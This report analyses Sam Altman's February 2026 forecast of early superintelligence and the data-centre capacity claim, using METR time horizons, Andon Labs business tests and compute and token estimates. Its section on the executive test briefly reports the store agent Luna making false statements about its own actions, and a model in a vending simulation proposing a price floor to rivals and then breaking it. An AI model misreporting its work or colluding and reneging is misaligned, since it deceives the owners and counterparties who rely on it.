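# Sam Altman's February 2026 forecast of early superintelligence

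## What Altman said in New Delhi

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said that early versions of superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms the best people, might be only a couple of years away. He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. In an interview the next day, he said that AI would advance faster than he had once expected and that the world was not prepared.

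Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to his speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. The summit took place from 16 to 21 February at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. It was the fourth government summit on AI, after Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and the first in the Global South. More than twenty heads of state attended, as did the leaders of Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rivals. Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated the summit on the day Altman spoke.

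### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

Altman's remarks depend on three terms that some of the reporting mixed up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025) describes it as "human-or-better intelligence" and reports that many researchers regard company leaders' claims that it is imminent as marketing. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

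A system that matched a competent accountant, programmer or physicist could count as AGI, but a superintelligence would have to outperform the best people in those fields. Altman's examples were running a major company and doing scientific research.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and a slow one takes longer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil described a slow takeoff in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, human-level AI would come around 2029, and humans and computers would essentially merge about sixteen years later, around 2045. Altman's June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", also argued that the change would unfold gradually, with each improvement becoming routine as it came.

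### The speech of 19 February

Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) lists the speech in a fifteen-minute slot just before one o'clock. Altman spoke for about eight minutes, and the forecast took less than thirty seconds, according to the timestamps in the transcript on Dailymotion. Digital Watch's automatic transcript has a few garbled lines elsewhere, but its wording of the forecast matches the Dailymotion transcript exactly.

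Altman opened by saying that over the previous year AI had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to producing research-level mathematics and new results in theoretical physics. He then said that "on our current trajectory" OpenAI believed the world "may be" only "a couple of years away from early versions of ...". Two years from the speech is early 2028. He named no month or year, and "a couple" is loose enough that a somewhat later date in 2028 would still fit the forecast.

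Altman opened by describing where the existing trend leads, so his forecast assumes that the trend holds. He also forecast only "early versions", which weakens the claim further. He said that a superintelligence would make a better chief executive than any human, or a better researcher than OpenAI's best scientists, "at some point on its development curve", so he did not promise that the first one would have that ability.

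Altman's second claim was that, "if we are right", data centres "could" hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. This is the only calendar date in the forecast, and it applies only to the capacity claim. It is roughly ten months after the early-2028 date that the arrival claim implies. Altman did not define intellectual capacity or explain how to add it up.

Altman's second claim is conditional on his first, because the words "if we are right" refer back to the previous sentence. He said that if superintelligence arrives when OpenAI expects, the balance of capacity could tip by the end of 2028.

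Altman attached no probability to anything in the speech, but invented figures can show how much the condition matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance of early superintelligence on Altman's schedule and, if it comes, a 60 per cent chance that the balance of capacity tips by the end of December 2028. The route Altman described then has a 30 per cent chance. The total could be higher, because many lesser systems might tip the balance without any superintelligence, a case Altman's sentence leaves open.

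Altman hedged his forecast several times. He used "may" in his claim about the arrival of early superintelligence and "could" in his claim about capacity. He then called this "an extraordinary statement to make" and said that "of course we could be wrong", but that he thought it deserved serious consideration. A minute or two later he said that AI would not unfold exactly as anyone predicted, and that "sometimes our best guesses are wrong".

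The forecast is very hard to refute because Altman said only that somebody might build a superintelligence by the summer of 2028. But he presented the timing as what OpenAI believes and asked governments to prepare for it, and people do not usually talk that way about a one-in-a-thousand chance. He seems to have thought the outcome was a real possibility, perhaps a likely one, though it is unclear from his words which he meant.

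Altman put the same condition on his economic forecast. If OpenAI was right "and systems continue to improve at this pace", he expected many things to become much cheaper, growth to speed up and AI to disrupt existing jobs. He gave no dates for these effects beyond "the coming years". He spent most of the remaining time on how the world should respond, including by spreading access to AI widely and perhaps creating an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate.

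### The Express Adda interview

On Friday 20 February, Altman spoke with Anant Goenka of *The Indian Express* at Express Adda, the newspaper's series of public conversations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) confirms the date and host. Four days later, the newspaper's audio arm, Express Audio, released a fifty-minute recording titled *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026). The format was forty quick questions, and Altman spoke more informally than he had at the lectern.

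Altman's most widely repeated remark came about 39 minutes into the video, according to the timestamps in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, a blog write-up with the fullest wording, reports that Goenka had asked about the resignation of Anthropic's "safety chief". Goenka loosely described this person as someone who had given up on AI safety as hopeless and wanted to write poetry. Altman replied that the part he agreed with was "the inside view at the companies". He said that the world was not prepared and that extremely capable models were coming soon. "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", he said, and he found that "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

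The description fits Mrinank Sharma, but "safety chief" overstates his role. Sharma led one group at Anthropic, the safeguards research team, and announced his resignation on 9 February in a letter that drew heavily on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, as Business Today (2026) reported. According to VKTR, he had led the team since its launch. Semafor used a more modest title in its headline, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026).

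Sharma's reasons also differed from the ones Altman endorsed. In the letter, as VKTR quotes it, Sharma warned of peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of interconnected crises, and complained of how hard it was to let values govern actions, both at Anthropic and personally. The speed of takeoff was Altman's own theme. Altman limited his agreement with the words "the part of it I agree with", so it would be wrong to cite the exchange as OpenAI's chief executive seconding a rival's whistleblower.

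About two minutes later, the talk turned to timelines. Goenka apparently attributed to Altman the view that AGI was a few years off. According to Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unofficial set of notes on the interview, Altman replied that he had said that about superintelligence, and that AGI was "pretty close at this point". Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) also quotes those words. Altman argued that systems could already do new research, build complex software and act as doctors or lawyers, and that people had got used to it.

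He then said that "given what I now expect to be a faster takeoff", superintelligence was "not that far off". That clause supplies reasoning that the speech lacked: AGI is close, the step from AGI to superintelligence will be short, and so superintelligence is fairly close as well. The argument needs both premises. The first is hard to assess because AGI has no agreed test. The second depends on how far AI can speed up AI research, and Altman said it was already doing so inside OpenAI.

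The interview is vaguer about dates than the speech. "Not that far off" could mean two years or six. Altman also didn't say how long the takeoff would last or when he had held his "original" view, though the June 2025 post is a fair guess at the kind of view he meant. The interview adds that he was expecting a quicker transition than the gentle one he had described eight months earlier.

Stellar Moments reports Altman saying that work would change more slowly than people in the AI industry predict, because society has more inertia than they allow for, even if the eventual change was huge. His forecast of a fast takeoff therefore concerns what AI systems can do, and is compatible with offices looking much the same for a while. He was less patient with one large firm, which had told him it would spend 2026 on strategy and 2027 on getting ready, then deploy AI in 2028. He called that plan a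 "catastrophic mistake".

### How the press reported the forecast

Several reports merged the two claims. *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) moves the date in its headline from the capacity claim to the arrival claim. The difference is slight, since two years from February 2026 is in 2028, but the change turns a loose interval into a deadline and hides that the year belonged to a second, dependent prediction. The article also misquotes Altman as saying that "more intellectual capacity may reside inside data centres than outside them". He said "could" rather than "may", and the quotation omits his words "of the world's".

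CiOL confused early superintelligence with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its report opens by saying that Altman had outlined a near-term path to AGI, and only further down describes a two-year projection for early superintelligence. Altman corrected the same mix-up in Goenka's interview. He thought AGI was nearly here already, so a reader who takes "two years" as his date for AGI will think he was much more cautious than he was.

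MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes both sentences almost exactly but begins the second at "By the end of 2028", omitting "If we are right". The capacity claim therefore reads as an unconditional prediction. Digital Watch printed the whole speech, but the summary at the top of its page dropped "early versions" and said Altman warned that "true superintelligence" could emerge within a few years.

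Other outlets reported his remarks better. Outlook Business treated superintelligence and data-centre capacity as separate claims. The Press Trust of India's wire story, which DT Next published as *Democratisation of AI only fair and safe path forward*, led with his policy message and reported that "early versions" of superintelligence could be a "couple of years away", without naming a year.

### The capacity claim again, in March

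Altman returned to the capacity claim three weeks later, on 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure summit in Washington held by the asset manager BlackRock. His interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* points out.

Altman now said that the term AGI "has ceased to have much meaning". TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a summary of the conversation, reports that he proposed two thresholds in its place. The first was when data centres hold more cognitive capacity than the world outside them, which he put at "maybe late 2028". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, gives the same date but has "potentially" instead of "maybe". The second was when the head of a major company or country, or a Nobel-winning scientist, can no longer do the job without heavy use of AI. In Rev's transcript, *Altman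 speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman says this one "may take a little bit longer, but probably not a lot longer".

In Washington, Altman gave the same date but changed the argument around it. In New Delhi, he had presented the tipping point in capacity as a consequence of superintelligence arriving. In Washington, according to TeamDay and Lichtenberg, he presented it as a separate milestone, without the qualifier "if we are right". He also expected it to come before leaders depend on AI, which is a much weaker condition than AI outperforming them. He told Ogunlesi that this dependence "doesn't mean that there will be an AI CEO", since a person would still have to take responsibility for the decisions.

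The capacity claim therefore has two versions. If there is no superintelligence in 2028, the February version gives no particular reason to expect data centres to hold most of the world's intellectual capacity that year, while the March version allows that they might, through the quantity of machine thinking alone. Altman has not said which version he means, and near the end of the BlackRock conversation he sounded less sure that the shift would happen at all. He said he did not know how GDP would relate to quality of life in a world where most intellectual capability sat in data centres, "but maybe we're going to find out".

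## What would count as early superintelligence

In Digital Watch's transcript, Altman says superintelligence would outdo any chief executive or the best scientists "at some point on its development curve". Both examples seem testable, but they may not apply to early superintelligence.

The word "early" leaves open whether a system must already outperform the best executives or the best scientists. If it must, an early superintelligence may still be slow, expensive or unpolished. If not, the term also covers any system at an early stage of development that will later surpass them, even if it is still worse than they are.

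On the looser reading, nobody could say in February 2028 whether the forecast had come true, because that would depend on which systems later grew into superintelligences. Even a model from 2026 might turn out to have been an early version of one. The stricter reading is a fairer test of a forecaster because it is the only one that could be shown false on schedule. Even the stricter reading requires only one of Altman's two examples, since he joined them with "or". A system that outdid every physicist would pass even if it could not manage a shop's stock.

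### Other definitions

The same system would not meet the best-known definition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A system that excelled only at physics would not qualify, nor would one that was only slightly better than the best chief executive. Bostrom allows a system to reach that level by thinking much faster than a person, even if no better, or by combining many lesser minds.

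OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI has no agreed test, so this definition doesn't provide one for superintelligence either. The 2023 piece also described systems that would outdo experts in most fields and match the output of one of the world's biggest companies. That is a different standard from Altman's 2026 one, in which the system does a chief executive's job. A million copies of a competent but unremarkable system might match a large firm's output without any of them being a good chief executive.

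Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind offered a more exact scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They compared systems with skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated breadth separately, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. Superintelligence requires superhuman performance across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

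The choice of definition matters because current AI is so uneven. Altman told Axios in September 2026 that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", which is progress towards his own bar but well short of Bostrom's "virtually all". Abilities are uneven even within technical work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record for mathematics on an index that combines many tests, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software. By February 2028 there could easily be a system that does research-level mathematics better than anyone alive and manages people badly. Altman could call that system an early superintelligence, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition, and it would count as superhuman only in the narrow sense on Google DeepMind's scale.

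### The executive test

No AI system has been put in charge of a major company, so there is no direct evidence on whether one could meet the executive half of Altman's standard. The closest experiments come from Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company that has models run very small businesses.

Its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, gives a model a vending machine business to run for one simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to exploit it, some deliveries never arrive, and some customers want refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, and even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

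In a competitive version reported in August 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure is not strictly comparable with the $63,000, since rivals push prices down. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, a tactic that takes some commercial skill but that a company's board might not want.

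Andon Labs has also opened real shops. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners of Andon Market, which opened there in April 2026, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' businesses, a lead agent acts as chief executive over other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. This design is a sensible way to test Altman's claim, which concerns an executive's decisions, not physical work.

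Luna has performed poorly so far. It hired staff but muddled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It told KTVU that it could make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the policy it had written and needed a reminder. By September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

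A café in Stockholm seems to have started better. Andon Labs gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over the business, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) looked at the results two weeks later. But a café with an AI boss may draw curious customers for two weeks no matter how well it is run.

In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. The businesses listed include a translation service, a seller of same-day funeral programmes and a business called Santa Picked Up. In early December 2026, eight of the listed businesses had made eleven sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. The losses alone prove little, because many human start-ups also lose money at first.

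These are small experiments, and a shop in a bad location can fail under any manager. Still, a system that struggles to run a boutique gives no reason to expect that it could run a multinational. Boards pay chief executives largely for strategy. Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' founders, has said that Luna can buy goods, set reasonable prices and find staff as separate tasks, but that "something more strategic" may be missing.

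### METR's time horizon

The case for expecting rapid improvement rests mostly on a different measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time humans take. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

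A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds at such tasks about half the time overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

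Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The widely reported figure of "over 16 hours" for April 2026 therefore means that the model had reached the limit of what METR could measure, and gives little indication of how far past it the model had gone.

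In November, METR published a longer and more varied set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with that update, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is close to the 105 days cited earlier in the year, and nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling METR found for 2019 to 2025.

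### Extending the trend to February 2028

If the horizon was 16 hours in early April 2026 and doubles every 105 days, it would reach roughly 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time skilled work, by 19 February 2028, two years after Altman's speech. The period between those dates is about 680 days, enough for about 6.5 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by about 90.

The newer figures give a similar result. Forty hours in September 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, becomes about 1,150 hours by February 2028. If growth slowed to the older seven-month doubling time, the result would be only about 230 hours, or six working weeks.

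The pace of growth matters far more here than the exact starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace an error of that size moves the date by about four months.

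A doubling of the time horizon at 500 hours may not mean the same as a doubling at five. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to examine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between two and thirty minutes and climbed steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The extrapolation to 2028 requires roughly another thirtyfold jump, into a range where almost nobody has measurements.

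This gives sceptics only limited support, because recent forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Models had reached roughly 40 hours by the autumn.

### From software projects to running a company

If the trend holds and a model in February 2028 can complete half of METR-style software projects that would take a person eight months, that would be some evidence about the executive test. Projects of that length require planning, setting priorities and recovering from mistakes, as an executive's job does. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels.

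But METR measures tasks by the time capable professionals need, whereas Altman's bar is the best executive in the world. A model could finish every task that METR's contractors can, however long, and still be no better than the best of them, except perhaps in speed. Bostrom might count great speed as one route to superintelligence, but Altman's examples concern the quality of the work.

METR also chose unusually tidy tasks for its main suite. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, much like work given to a new hire or a freelancer. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate people's jobs, and it found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole. A chief executive's decision to buy a competitor is much harder to check, because the consequences may take years to appear and nobody finds out what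 would have happened otherwise.

METR tried to test this kind of work in its November update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The research institute Epoch AI tested six models on its own everyday work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index.

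This is a bigger problem for the forecast if AI is improving more slowly at messy work as well as being behind on it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal tasks. Tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times as long in the chart-based estimates as in OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Part of that gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. The ratios are rough because he inferred the chart-based figures from a separate index of model ability.

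A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast at messy work as it does at METR's tasks, its progress on messy work would trail by about 18 months, and the forecast would only be late. Naam argues that it improves more slowly at messy work, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period for inferring a trend. But if he is right, the gap will keep widening, and a horizon of 1,400 hours on software would be little evidence of who should run a company.

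### Reliability

A company also cannot use a chief executive who succeeds at important work only half the time. METR publishes time horizons at 80 per cent success but not at 99 per cent, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead approached the problem with questions that most people find easy.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which a model passed a family only if it answered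 all four questions correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this standard, from 80.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Small differences grow quickly under that rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was only 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when it had to be right all sixteen times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, a single-try score of 97.8 per cent would mean getting all sixteen tries right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Once found, such errors are easier to plan around than random ones.

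The exam does not establish that people are more consistent than models. Human raters scored 90.8 per cent on a single try at the original questions, below the best models, and Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether the same person would be right sixteen times in a row. They also chose questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, and kept only those that at least three of four raters could solve. Both choices favour people.

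About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, a weakness that would seldom matter in a chief executive's work. Another 8 per cent are more worrying, because the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of the question. For instance, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition Kelly and colleagues had altered. An executive who reads an unusual contract as if it were the standard one makes the same kind of mistake, which can cost a company a great deal of money.

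Even rare errors add up over a long job. If a system gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. Human executives make mistakes too, but their companies usually survive because colleagues, auditors and boards catch many of those mistakes. An AI chief executive could have the same help or check its own work, so the 36 per cent figure illustrates the risk of running a system unsupervised but does not predict how every AI-run firm would perform.

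## Measuring intellectual capacity inside and outside data centres

Altman's claim is about total intellectual capacity, so testing it requires a unit of measurement, which he did not specify. He could have meant the operations that chips and brains perform, the words they produce, the work they could do or the energy they use. The results differ so much between these measures that the choice of measure matters more than how fast AI grows.

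### Processing power

The simplest comparison counts operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic:

*chips × operations per second per chip*, against *people × operations per second per brain*

Nobody can directly measure how many operations per second a brain performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith therefore estimated how much processing would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does. He used four methods and consulted more than 30 experts. One method starts from synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each crossing, it would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second to match the whole brain.

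Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software. At that rate, matching all 8.3 billion people alive would take 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 8.4 billion of them would be needed. If a brain needs only 10¹³ operations per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, 84 million would be enough.

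Epoch AI converts the world's many kinds of AI chips into H100 equivalents. In its *AI Chip Sales*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. Cuofano's *The State of AI Compute* (2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025. This figure is probably higher because the later count includes the last months of that year.

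The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, so about 14 million of Cuofano's 21.3 million H100 equivalents were new that year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, chip makers would add about 36 million H100 equivalents in 2026, 89 million in 2027 and 222 million in 2028. The stock would reach roughly 57 million at the end of 2026, more than 140 million at the end of 2027 and 370 million at the end of 2028. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected only 100 million at the end of 2027, even though it is part of a 2025 scenario known for its early dates.

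Even so, 370 million is only 4 per cent of the 8.4 billion needed to match humanity's processing power on Carlsmith's central figure. At the same growth rate, data centres would reach that total in about 2032. On the low figure, they would pass the required 84 million during 2027 and have more than four times humanity's processing power by Altman's date.

These results depend partly on which operations are counted. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work. Counting those operations halves both thresholds, to about 4.2 billion and 42 million. Data centres would then have passed the low threshold in the second half of 2026 but would still be below the central one in 2028.

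These are also peak speeds, which chips rarely come near when running models. In its work on OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that they achieve 5 to 30 per cent of the peak. At that rate, 370 million H100 equivalents do the work of 18 to 111 million running at peak speed, and may not reach even the threshold of 84 million. The figure for brains should be reduced too, because people sleep for a third of the day and much of a brain's processing goes on seeing and keeping the body upright, which few people would call intellectual.

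### Words and thoughts

Altman himself has compared ChatGPT's output with that of humans. In August 2025, he told reporters over dinner in San Francisco that if ChatGPT kept growing, it would at some point say "more words a day than all humans say", Axios reported.

By a common estimate, a person speaks about 16,000 words a day. That is about 21,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the world's 8.3 billion people together speak about 180 trillion tokens a day. But people think much more than they say. Epoch AI assumed that thought runs at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵) tokens a day for the whole population.

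Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all AI providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. That is about 440 trillion a day, more than twice the total for human speech, but it probably includes the tokens that models read as well as those they write. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, as Epoch AI assumes for ordinary requests, they write about 49 trillion a day, or roughly a quarter of human speech and 2 per cent of human thought.

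The number of tokens that models produce has been growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, it would overtake human speech around the end of 2026 and reach about 20 quadrillion a day by the end of 2028, ten times the total for human thought. But Epoch AI calculates that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year. If chips limit usage growth to that rate, models will produce about 1.2 quadrillion tokens a day at the end of 2028, far more than human speech and slightly less than human thought.

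Goldman Sachs expects slower growth, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030, or 24 times the 2026 level. At a steady growth rate, the total would reach roughly 0.8 quadrillion a day in 2028, less than half of human thought. The bank's forecast implies 5 quadrillion a month in 2026, but Exponential View's estimate for the spring of that year was already above 13 quadrillion. Unless the two counts cover different things, the bank's starting figure is too low.

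Altman spoke of capacity, which can exceed actual use. Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's AI chips could generate if they did nothing else. It based the estimate on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI processing power at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

The result depends heavily on the length of each request. A model first processes the whole request and stores intermediate results for every token. It rereads those results for each token it writes, so with long requests the chips spend more time waiting for data from memory. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000, which is closer to a long session of agent work.

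Those rates come to 1.7 quadrillion tokens a day on short requests and 43 trillion on long ones. Growth of 3.4-fold a year would multiply them by 39 in three years. At the end of 2028, the same kinds of chip could generate 68 quadrillion tokens a day on short requests, over thirty times human thought, or 1.7 quadrillion on long ones, slightly less than human thought. On this measure, Altman's claim looks quite secure for chat and borderline for sustained work.

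The measure's weakness is that tokens vary so much in value. Google handles about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and Epoch AI attributes much of its lead to search summaries. If a million people search for the same football result, Google's models may write a million nearly identical paragraphs, and counting them all would overstate the gain in the world's intellectual capacity. The number of machine tokens equivalent to one human token also depends on the task. GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would think while doing the same job. On METR's software tasks, however, it needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour and about 30,000 tokens of thought.

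### Workers

Counting work instead of words gets round part of that problem. In the same study of OpenAI, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" the company could deploy with GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025. The formula is a single division:

*tokens generated per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's day of work*

Epoch AI estimated the numerator, OpenAI's daily tokens, in two ways. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI also estimated about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages, plus an allowance for business customers. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

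The denominator is harder to estimate. If one machine token were worth one token of human thought, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 80 million workers. Using the token counts from METR's software tasks, it would have had between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI's combined median estimate is 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is only modestly reliable.

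Dividing the same chips' output by Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's inputs imply that GPT-5 used between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on a task that takes a person an hour, while a brain running at Carlsmith's rate would use 3.6 × 10¹⁸. The two estimates of the number of workers differ because, for tasks it could do at all, GPT-5 needed between 6 and 360 times less processing than Carlsmith's estimate implies for a brain. Comparing raw processing power therefore understates machines' capacity for those tasks, and it gives no information about the tasks they cannot do.

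Other counts differ because they measure different things. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, fewer than Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone. One of its methods calculates how many digital employees could be hired with the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay. This measures demand, whereas Altman's claim is about what the machines could do.

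*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) has the best figures for potential supply. It converts projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027 into chips and then into agents, because this fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

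An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, against 40 for a full-time employee. Agents may also work faster than people, and they can do only some of what people do. So the number that bears on Altman's claim is:

*agents running at once × (168 ÷ 40) × speed relative to a person × share of tasks they can do*

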